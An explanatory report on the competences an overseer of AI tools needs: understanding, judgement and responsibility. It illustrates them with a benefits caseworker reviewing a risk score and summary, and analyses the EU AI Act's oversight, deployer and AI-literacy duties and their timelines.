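# Competence for human oversight of AI tools: understanding, judgement and responsibility

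## What an overseer does, and the three competences the task needs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Pilots and nuclear plant operators have supervised automatic systems for decades. Oversight has become a matter of law because public offices, hospitals, banks and employers now use AI tools to score, sort and summarise the cases of individual people. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* that the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include tools in critical areas of public administration, education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider, which develops the system, must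 design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the deployer, which uses it in its work, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

The competence an overseer needs has three main parts. Understanding is knowing what kind of thing an AI output is, what it is based on and what it does not show. Judgement is the ability to tell reliable outputs from unreliable ones in actual cases and act accordingly. Responsibility is knowing which decisions are one's own, what one is accountable for and to whom, and when to pass a matter to someone else. No statute divides the subject this way, and other divisions exist. This one is useful because a person can have any two of the three and still fail at the task, which is easiest to see in a single case.

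### One claim, from output to record

A caseworker in a benefits office decides claims for help with rent. For each claim, an AI tool gives him a risk score from 0 to 100 and a half-page summary of the file. A high score means that the claim resembles past claims in which investigators later found false or mistaken statements. The caseworker must decide the claim himself. He may set the score aside if he writes down why, but only the office's fraud unit may open an investigation.

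The office is invented, but real agencies use similar tools. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) cites a cross-state assessment which found that AI already handles document processing, fraud detection and eligibility work in US benefits offices. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the probability of fraud in requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, according to DWP's public record *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025). The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a counterpart to the drafted summary, a pilot tool that summarised asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. Specialists read every summary before the officials saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and 23% of users were not fully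 confident in the rest, according to the department's later answer to Parliament, available in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Newer models may well do better.

On Monday night the tool processes a warehouse worker's file, about sixty pages of forms, payslips, bank statements and notes of phone calls. It returns a score of 81 and a summary with two points relevant to the claim: she works 20 hours a week, and her bank account has received three 400-euro payments from the same private account. On Wednesday a letter arrives from her employer with the news that her contract has ended. The caseworker opens the case on Thursday.

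He needs understanding before he checks anything. He has to know that the score of 81 measures resemblance. It does not mean there is an 81 per cent chance that the woman lied, and it contains no fact about her that he could put to her in an interview. He also has to know that the summary covers the file as it stood on Monday, so it cannot include Wednesday's letter, however good the model is.

He then needs judgement to choose what to check. He cannot reread sixty pages for every claim, since the office bought the summary to spare him that work. He checks her working hours because they determine how much help she gets. The contract allows "up to 20 hours", but the payslips show 11, so the summary is wrong on that point. The three payments look more suspicious, but the bank statements match the summary to the cent. Good judgement here means correcting the hours and leaving the payments as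 they stand.

According to a phone note, the money is a loan from her sister to cover the rent, which the office's rules do not count as income. The caseworker corrects the hours, takes account of the letter, sets the score aside and grants the claim. To do so, he has to know that the decision is his even when the score is high. He also has to know the limits of his authority. If he had still suspected fraud, the fraud unit would have been responsible for the next step. He records what he changed and why, and reports the misread contract to the team that maintains the tool. If someone later asks for the reasons behind his decision, the system's score of 81 will not be an adequate answer, whichever way he decided.

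Without understanding, a diligent caseworker may compare the summary line by line with Monday's documents, correct the hours, and still calculate the benefit from a job that no longer exists. He may also treat the 81 as a finding and ask the woman to disprove it.

A caseworker without judgement may know that language models leave things out and still pass this summary. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on work-sample tests of AI use, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) stress that a person can know that models invent things and still fail to catch an invention in their own work under time pressure. Poor judgement can also lead the caseworker to wrongly strike out the three payments because they look like something a machine would make up.

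Without responsibility, he may find every error and do nothing about it, because he thinks the score is the office's decision and his job is just to enter it. Or he may overstep his role and start questioning the woman's sister.

Passing the faulty summary would often be a case of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition from the psychological literature, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The paper adds that the bias is most likely with good tools. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to attend to something else, and people become careless after a long run without bad consequences.

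The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a tool even when its output is useful. Staff can avoid both extremes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The workers followed the tool in part, and did so less often when a technical glitch had displayed the wrong score. This evidence comes from staff doing their normal work, though with only one tool in one service.

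### Overseeing a tool and being in its loop

The definition of oversight at the start of this section is shortened from one developed at a week-long seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers in Germany in 2025. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate work by people who aim to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The word "deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it. It is useful when a clerk happens to notice a bad summary, but no organisation should rely on that happening.

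"Human in the loop" means an arrangement in which a person reviews an AI output before it takes effect. People often use the phrase as if it meant the same thing as human oversight. In the parliamentary answer *Asylum*, the British minister Alex Norris (2026) applied it to the asylum summariser, saying that the tool is an aid and that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. Having an official review the output before it takes effect does not ensure that the review is any good.

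*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop" from a person "on the loop" by asking what would happen if that person did nothing. The person is in the loop, and works as a gate, if no decision could be made, and is on the loop, and works as a switch, if the decision would be made anyway but the person could stop or change it. On their account, only the switch can provide oversight, which requires someone who is prepared for the role and able to watch the process from outside and correct it. An official who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking still works as a gate, but is not an overseer.

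The benefits caseworker holds both roles. No claim goes through without him, and the office also relies on him to notice when the tool goes wrong. European law allows this combination. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg says that overseers under the AI Act can be employees who use the system for their own work. Baum and Laux still see a danger in combining the roles, because someone who runs a process has less distance from it and may have other interests. If the caseworker's manager judges him by how many claims he closes, the time he spends questioning the tool counts against him. Baum and Laux suggest adding a more independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the tool to show when the person disagrees with an independent benchmark.

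DWP has chosen a different arrangement for its advances model. An employee decides every request that the model flags, but does not see the risk rating or learn that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a control group. There is a good reason to hide the score, since people who have seen a high number tend to notice the evidence that fits it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. But nobody can monitor an output without knowing it exists, so the employee does not oversee the model in Gaube and colleagues' sense. Staff elsewhere in the department oversee it by running regular fairness assessments and comparing the model's referrals with a random sample. For 2024/25, they found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. The department's record has "N/A" in the field for required training.

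### Three layers and three goals

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers because one person rarely sees enough. The caseworker provides real-time oversight, dealing with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight covers the tool's behaviour over many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

Their worked example from hiring is close to the benefits office. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, so the score can drop for reasons unrelated to the job. A hiring manager watches the sound quality and error rate for each applicant and can ignore the score. A technician watches whether scores shift for whole groups, and a compliance officer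 decides whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness. The hiring manager looks at applicants one at a time, so she could not find the group pattern however skilled she was. The benefits caseworker can likewise see that one warehouse worker's 81 was misleading, but not whether the tool gives high scores to everyone with irregular hours, and the best he can do is report the case to people who can find out. Gaube and colleagues also noticed a risk in the hiring case that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

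In every layer, the overseer follows the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring further: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The employer's letter shows why this division helps. If the post room had scanned the letter into another system, the caseworker could not have found it, however skilled he was. If it was in the file and he skipped it, the failure was his own or the result of his workload.

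How much competence an overseer needs depends on what the organisation wants from the role. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals of increasing difficulty. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the tool fails or reaches its limits. For example, if the tool cannot read a handwritten file and returns nothing, the caseworker has to decide the claim himself. He needs to recognise that the tool has failed and still know how to do the job without it.

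Error detection is harder, because the tool returns something that looks normal and the caseworker must find out that it is wrong. Synergy, in which person and tool together do better than either alone, is the hardest. It requires the overseer to accept outputs when they are right and reject them when they are wrong, a skill researchers call appropriate reliance. A caseworker who rejected every score above 80 would catch many errors but contribute nothing to synergy, because he would also reject the correct warnings. If an organisation promises synergy but trains its staff only for handover, they cannot deliver it.

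### Four conditions of effective oversight

Competence alone does not make oversight work. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer can reduce risk only if four conditions all hold.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button gives causal power, but a comment box that nobody reads is what they call a pseudo-option. Epistemic access means knowing well enough what the tool is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control means being able to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or numbing boredom can prevent. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake. On their account, the first three are also the conditions of moral responsibility. All four come in degrees, and how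 much is enough depends on the setting.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the definition on purpose. For them a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which makes the four conditions easier to meet but does not replace them. The three competences match the conditions unevenly:

| Condition | In the caseworker's office | What competence contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | He knows what the score means, and sees that the hours are wrong | Understanding and judgement, together with knowledge of benefit rules |
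| Self-control | He can stay attentive on the fortieth claim of the day | A little: training can help him notice that his attention is slipping |
| Fitting intentions | He wants the right decision more than a quick one | Some: responsibility tells him what the role asks of him, but cannot make him care |
| Causal power | The software lets him set the score aside, and the office acts on it | Nothing, where the office has not granted the power |

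Competence contributes mostly to epistemic access. Understanding gives the overseer general knowledge of the tools, for example that summaries have a cut-off date and that scores measure resemblance, while judgement lets the overseer recognise that a particular summary misreads a particular contract.

The picture is less clear for intentions. Knowing that the decision is their own may well make overseers more careful, and Sterz and colleagues expect a sense of accountability to have that effect. But they also see that it could backfire. If overseers must file a report each time they override the tool, some will let a bad output stand to avoid having to justify themselves. The caseworker's office has such a rule, so he must write an explanation if he sets the 81 aside but not if he accepts it. Training won't remove that imbalance, but the office could by asking for a reason in both cases.

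Sterz and colleagues list training and expertise among the things that can increase causal power. An operator can learn a manoeuvre that she did not know the controls allowed, but she can only learn to use controls that exist. If the benefits software rejects any decision that departs from the score, or a supervisor reverses every override, even a highly competent caseworker cannot change the outcome. The authority to override or stop the tool comes from the organisation. Testing a caseworker's skill does not show whether he has this authority, so an employer who wants to show that oversight works must demonstrate the authority separately.

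### Why three parts, and what they leave out

Official guidance already comes close to this division. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI*, a page in its manual for people who run public services, tells them to understand what a system does and where its limits lie, to check that outputs are accurate enough, reliable and appropriate for the people affected, and to keep people responsible for decisions. The match is loose, because the guidance puts checking under the heading "Understand the system" and addresses whole services more than individual overseers. It also asks that those responsible be able to understand, challenge and, where necessary, override AI outputs, and overriding takes permission as well as skill. Even so, the guidance evidently treats all three elements as necessary, and it was not written to defend a theory of competence.

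The best reason to keep the three competences separate is that each fails differently and calls for a different remedy. An hour's explanation may be enough to teach a caseworker that the summary stops at Monday. Learning to catch "up to 20 hours" takes practice on real files with real errors in them. If he does not know whether he may set a score aside, the office may never have told him, and the remedy is a clear rule. A single mark for "AI competence" would not show which of these was missing.

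The main objection is that the division leaves out knowledge of the job. The warehouse worker's case depended on whether a loan from a sister counts as income, which is set out in the benefit rules. An overseer also needs job knowledge to judge what a summary should contain. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could help trace the themes of a case over time but could not correctly identify which case notes bore on a family's goals, especially in complex cases. The researchers attributed this to the discretion social workers exercise based on their professional practice. Later models may narrow the gap, but an overseer will still need to know why a note matters to notice that a summary has left it out.

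Judging reliability therefore always takes job knowledge as well as skill with AI. Peh and colleagues deliberately exclude job knowledge from their test by giving candidates every fact the work needs and having markers judge the work against those facts. This is sensible for an examination that has to serve many professions, but not for appointing an overseer, who has to know already, for example, that loans are not income. Job knowledge is best treated as a precondition, because an employer who tested only the three competences could appoint someone unable to decide a claim. Employers can already establish job knowledge through qualifications, supervision and experience, and the three competences are what an overseer needs in addition when an AI tool is introduced.

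A newer objection is that the tools may soon check themselves. In simulations that Peh and colleagues ran in October 2026, a current commercial model corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source, in all 15 runs on two tasks, and noticed two conflicting figures in 10 runs out of 10. A caseworker who only compares a summary with its source may soon add little to what such a model can do. But the model could not take account of information that arrived after it had answered, and some of the harder questions were about whose decision something was. Human judgement therefore involves less routine comparison and more cases like Wednesday's letter, and responsibility matters more relative to the other two competences.

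Other authors divide the competences differently, usually because they have a wider purpose. Peh and colleagues, whose institute is developing a commercial test, group six competencies under two questions. The first, "value", is whether AI makes a person's work better, and it covers speed, work outside one's own field and control of AI agents. The second, "trust", is whether others can rely on the result, and it covers safety with data, reliability and accountability. An employer who pays for an AI tool cares about both. Oversight is mainly about trust, and it should include data safety, which the three-part division does not make obvious. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's bank statements into an unapproved chatbot to check the summary may show good judgement about the summary while breaking the office's rules on data.

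*A Socio-technical approach to AI literacy*, a guest article on the OECD's AI policy site, has four dimensions: understanding AI, critical thinking and evaluation, responsible use, and "human-in-the-loop", meaning practices that preserve human agency, oversight and accountability. The first two closely match this report's competences of understanding and judgement. Responsibility is split between the other two, with privacy and fairness under responsible use and accountability under "human-in-the-loop". That arrangement may be better for a general course on AI, but the benefits caseworker has a narrower need to know, while working on a case, whether the decision is his to make.

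## What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign people who are able to oversee them. For the warehouse worker's rent claim, the provider is the company that sells the scoring tool and the deployer is the benefits office. An office that built its own tool would have both duties, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities that develop a system and put it into service under their own name. The definition is reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

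Neither article puts a duty on the caseworker. If he approves every summary without checking it, a regulator has to take that up with his employer or the supplier.

Both articles cover only high-risk systems. The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* lists certain tools that control access to essential public and private services as high-risk, and a risk score for rent claims very probably belongs among them. The rules would still apply to the office even though a human makes the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification because it does not change the system's purpose.

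### What the provider must make possible

Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A field for overriding the score is a built-in measure, while a rule that caseworkers open the payslips before relying on an income figure is for the office to carry out.

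Paragraph 4 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. The supplier of the rent tool would have to tell the office that a summary covers only the documents in the file when the tool ran. The word "relevant" limits the requirement, since a caseworker needs to know the cut-off date but not the mathematics of the model.

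Under point (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially where a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions, as the rent tool does.

Point (c) covers interpreting the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools and methods are available. The caseworker has to be able to find out what a score of 81 means.

Point (d) is the power to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A caseworker must therefore be able to leave the tool's score out of the decision on an individual claim. An annual meeting at which staff may complain about the tool would not meet this requirement.

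Point (e) requires a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This requirement suits a surgical robot better than a tool that produces a score. For the rent tool, a safe state presumably means that the office goes on deciding claims by hand. The caseworker need not be the person who can stop the tool. The Act refers to overseers in the plural, and an office may have good reason not to let one clerk switch off a tool that two hundred others are using.

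All five points describe what the system must enable overseers to do, which does not guarantee that they do it. If the supplier explains the score clearly and the caseworker never reads the explanation, the supplier is probably not in breach. Whether the caseworker reads it depends mostly on his employer.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only provision in Article 14 that requires people to have competence.

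In Baum and Laux's terms, the two reviewers work as a gate, since nothing happens without them, whereas points (d) and (e) describe a switch. The gate can still fail if the second reviewer simply trusts the first. The word "separately" suggests that each should examine the match independently, but the paragraph contains no rule on whether the second reviewer may see the first's answer.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those fields can end in an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second reviewer where a mistake would harm the person most. The ordinary duty to have a competent overseer still applies.

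### What the deployer must add

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the "necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act does not define competence, and Article 26 sets no examination, qualification or number of training hours.

"Necessary" has to mean necessary for something, most obviously the oversight that Article 14 describes. Laux and Ruschemeier read the two articles together in this way in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. On that reading, the caseworker is competent if he can actually do what the system enables him to do: understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret the score and decide when to set it aside. This leaves open how well he must do these things, since a caseworker who catches half of the faulty summaries can do all of them to some extent.

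Article 26(1) obliges deployers to use the system according to its instructions, while Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates. A provider could therefore write into the instructions that overseers need practice on files with known errors, and a deployer who ignored this would have to justify doing so. Providers have little commercial reason to include such a requirement, since it makes the product more expensive to use.

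The list includes authority and support as separate items from training, so an office that trained its caseworkers well but let a supervisor reverse every override would still not meet the requirement. Proving competence is harder for a deployer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes effective oversight among the requirements that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

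AI literacy is a broader but less demanding standard. Article 3(56) defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and affected persons to deploy AI in an informed way and to gain awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition covers the claimant as well as the office. It doesn't include the ability to catch errors in actual cases, so a person could meet it fully and still approve the summary that changed 11 hours to 20.

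### Where the three competences appear in the wording

The table sets the main phrases against the three competences and against authority. The match is an interpretation.

| Phrase in the Act | Provision | Who must act | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | 14(4)(a) | Provider | Understanding |
| "duly monitor its operation", including for anomalies | 14(4)(a) | Provider | Judgement |
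| "remain aware" of automation bias | 14(4)(b) | Provider | Understanding of one's own weakness; judgement only if the awareness changes what one does |
| "correctly interpret" the output | 14(4)(c) | Provider | Understanding, with some judgement in unusual cases |
| "disregard, override or reverse" the output | 14(4)(d) | Provider | Judgement about when to do it; authority to do it |
| "intervene" or use a "stop" button | 14(4)(e) | Provider | Authority, in the form of a working control; judgement about when to use it |
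| "necessary competence" | 26(2), 14(5) | Deployer | Undefined; can include all three |
| "training" | 26(2), 14(5) | Deployer | A means of acquiring competence |
| "authority" | 26(2), 14(5) | Deployer | Authority |
| "necessary support" | 26(2) | Deployer | A condition of the workplace, such as time or expert help |
| "skills, knowledge and understanding" | 3(56) | Defines a term used in Article 4 | Mostly understanding |

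The table has no row for responsibility because nothing in these provisions requires overseers to know which decisions are theirs, what they answer for, or when to pass a case to someone else. The definition of AI literacy mentions "rights and obligations", but these belong to providers, deployers and affected persons, and an employee who oversees a tool is normally none of the three.

One can still derive part of it. A caseworker cannot decide to override a score unless he knows the decision is his. Article 26(5) also requires a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to tell the provider and the authorities, and to suspend the system's use. An office will rarely learn of a problem unless the people who see the outputs know to report it, and to whom. The misread contract in the warehouse worker's file would not trigger this duty by itself, but forty such errors might.

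The Act may leave the overseer's responsibility undefined on purpose. It grew out of product safety law, which places duties on organisations, and a regulation for the whole Union could hardly prescribe who signs off decisions in a local benefits office. But deployers must then define that responsibility themselves, and one that never does can still point to a trained employee with an override button as evidence of oversight.

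### What a duty to keep people "aware" can achieve

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, point (b) is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and automation bias is the only psychological bias in the Act. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the opposite fault. The term "automation bias" was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and the legislative history does little to explain it. An opinion of the European Parliament had cited experiments and called for training and safety by design to overcome the bias, but the recitals of the final Act no longer contain that explanation.

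Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the two it should bind. Psychologists have linked automation bias to the design of the interface and how it presents information, but also to tiredness, conscientiousness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability for the outcome and the social environment. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while nearly everything else on that list depends on the employer or the overseer. For example, the supplier of the rent tool can print a warning beside the score, but it cannot stop the office from giving each caseworker forty claims a day.

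They therefore argue that Article 26(2) should also oblige deployers to make overseers aware of the bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. The article does not mention automation bias, and they claim only that their interpretation is possible and plausible. This reading is sensible, since it would be odd for legislators to consider the bias important enough to name but let the employer who sets the workload ignore it.

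Laux and Ruschemeier also expect providers to interpret the duty too narrowly, as a requirement to notify that could be met by a paragraph in the manual stating that people tend to over-rely on AI. But Article 14 opens by requiring that people be able to oversee the system *effectively*, and they argue that this word means nothing if nobody checks whether a warning made anyone more aware. They conclude that the duty requires measures that reduce the likelihood of the bias. This goes well beyond the Act's phrase "enabled to remain aware", and a provider's lawyer would surely object that the legislators could have written "reduce" if they had meant it. Laux and Ruschemeier concede that the weak wording may reflect the state of the science, since researchers do not yet know enough about the causes and remedies in high-risk uses.

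A strong duty also has a drawback, because a provider who fears a fine for over-reliance has a reason to design the system so that people reject its output too often. The provider does not bear the consequences of the resulting errors. The office loses time when caseworkers reread sixty pages because of a red banner warning them to trust nothing, and a claimant is harmed when a caseworker strikes out a true statement that would have helped her. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate such errors for the sake of human autonomy.

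Enforcement is the weakest point because bias is hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal law. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a failure to enable awareness could bring a substantial fine. But if the caseworker accepted one wrong summary, he may have over-relied on the tool, or he may have checked carefully and missed the error. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions, and researchers normally do it by experiment. Recreating an office's work as an experiment afterwards would cost too much in most proceedings. A standard test of susceptibility might help one day, but psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious social bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

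Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who review the conditions of oversight. An expert could examine what the provider told overseers about automation bias and the time stamps of their decisions. If the logs showed a caseworker approving sixty-page files in twenty seconds each, all afternoon, most people could tell without an expert that the caseworker was not reading them properly.

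To call a decision biased, one must also know what the unbiased decision would have been. This is easy for the hours in the contract, because the payslips show 11, but it is often impossible for fairness. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider states that every group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer may reasonably decide that the process was fair. The threshold does not bind him in any case, because he has to apply EU discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context. If he accepts the list, nobody can easily show whether he over-relied on the tool or exercised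 his judgement.

The oversight duty can probably lead to better interfaces, honest instructions and records that an expert can examine later, all of which a regulator can inspect. It has much less influence over what an individual overseer is thinking at a given moment.

### From ensuring literacy to supporting it

Article 4 is much broader than the rules on overseers because it covers providers and deployers of any AI system, including a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements. From 2 February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf.

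*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording with effect from 27 July. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They must still consider people's knowledge, experience and training, the context of use, and the people on whom the organisation will use the system. A new sentence clarifies that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, must adopt recommendations that take European competence frameworks into account.

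Suppose the benefits office shows its staff an hour-long video about AI and nobody learns anything from it. Under the old Article 4, the office was at risk, although it could argue that it had done its best. Under the new version, it has a much better defence, because it took a measure and does not have to achieve a result. The video does not help the office under Article 26(2), which requires the person assigned to oversee the rent tool to have the necessary competence. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, confirm that the amendment did not change the high-risk obligations.

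In the recitals, the legislators explained that stakeholders had told them a strict obligation did not suit every type of organisation, and that data indicated an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. They added that literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the change as pragmatic. Another argument for the change is that a company cannot sensibly plan to meet an undefined standard. As Velasco and colleagues point out, neither the Act nor the Commission ever specified what level of literacy was "sufficient".

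While the law was still a proposal, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended keeping a duty on providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy (EDPB, *114th Plenary meeting*). They said new tasks for the Commission or the member states should complement that duty, not replace it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, their reasons were that literacy helps people understand AI concepts, raises ethical and social awareness, and helps people protect fundamental rights. The legislators accepted this in part. They kept a binding duty on providers and deployers, but it no longer requires them to ensure literacy.

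Velasco and colleagues criticise the softer wording for a different reason. They think it reduces companies' legal exposure without making the duty clearer. They also found no published evidence that any literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 calls for. Company courses mostly teach people to be productive with the tools, while the law addresses how systems fail. Researchers designed the validated literacy tests for students and the general population.

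That finding supports both sides. Penalties for missing a level that nobody can measure in a workforce are hard to justify. But an employer who does not have to achieve a result has less reason to find out whether the training works. The softer duty seems sensible for the bakery. It would seem sensible for overseers too if Article 26(2) already applied, but that article is not yet in application.

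### When the duties apply

The original date for most of the high-risk rules was 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The data protection authorities had expressed concern about the delay, given how fast AI is changing. Articles 14 and 26 now take effect as follows:

| Class of system | Date |
|---|---|
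| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date, with no significant change of design afterwards | No date |
| The same older systems, if intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

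Under the last two rows, if the benefits office starts using the rent tool before December 2027 and the design stays the same, neither the office nor the supplier has to comply until August 2030, six years after the Act entered into force. Private deployers may have no deadline at all. According to the recitals, the date that counts is when the first unit of a type and model reached the EU market. A bank could apparently start using a credit-scoring system in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26(2) to have a competent person oversee it, if a provider first sold the system in 2027.

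A significant change of design ends the exemption. Suppliers of tools built on language models often replace the underlying model, and this might well count as such a change, although the recitals contain no such example.

Physical products have further exceptions. The Commission may limit Article 14 for products in Section A where other EU law protects people equally well, but this power does not extend to Article 26. Articles 14 and 26 no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028. The list of provisions it must carry over includes the requirements for a system that people can oversee. The list omits Article 26, so it does not oblige the Commission to reproduce the duty to assign a competent person.

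Until December 2027, the new Article 4 is the only one of these provisions in force for people who oversee high-risk systems. Data protection law has its own rules on human review, which do not depend on this timetable.

### Guidelines and standards

Official guidance could still define "competence" before the duties begin, but as of early December 2026, no available document appears to define it for overseers.

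In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment. They help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk, not who may oversee it. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that the consultation ran until 23 June and that the guidelines will not be binding, because the Court of Justice has the final word on the Act. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. These would be the natural place to explain Article 26(2), and the amending regulation expressly requires the Commission to give guidance on Article 26. There is no sign so far that the Commission has published them.

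The AI Board does not seem to have adopted its recommendations on literacy either. The recitals suggest two frameworks that the Commission and member states could draw on: DigComp, which sets out digital competences for citizens, and a framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Drawing on them may produce a good account of what everyone should know about AI, but a framework written for school pupils is unlikely to provide the standard that a fraud-score reviewer has to meet.

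The remaining hope is a harmonised technical standard, meaning a European standard whose reference the Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Act, a system built to such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for these standards in May 2023. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines, in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

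One of the unfinished standards is prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight. According to DIN, the German standards institute (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), the draft appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. StandICT.eu's summary says the standard will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for oversight in any sector, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The summary does not mention a level of competence for overseers. Such a standard can specify what a supplier must explain and which controls it must build, but it may be less useful to an employer who wants to know how good a caseworker has to be.

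Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, so that the legal duty reflects current science. But a provider could follow the standard faithfully and find a year later that the research had changed.

Velasco and colleagues have made a more specific proposal for employers, which sorts workers into three cumulative tiers by how they deal with AI. The highest tier is for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. These people should be able to monitor the system, recognise malfunctions and gradual drift, detect bias, and know when and how to intervene or override. They also need to know when to escalate, which is part of the tier below. The employer would document an assessment of each overseer's competence and review it every year, or whenever the system changes. Velasco and colleagues advise against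 a certificate for now because no validated method exists for measuring what the training has taught.

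## Human review rules in data protection law and outside the EU

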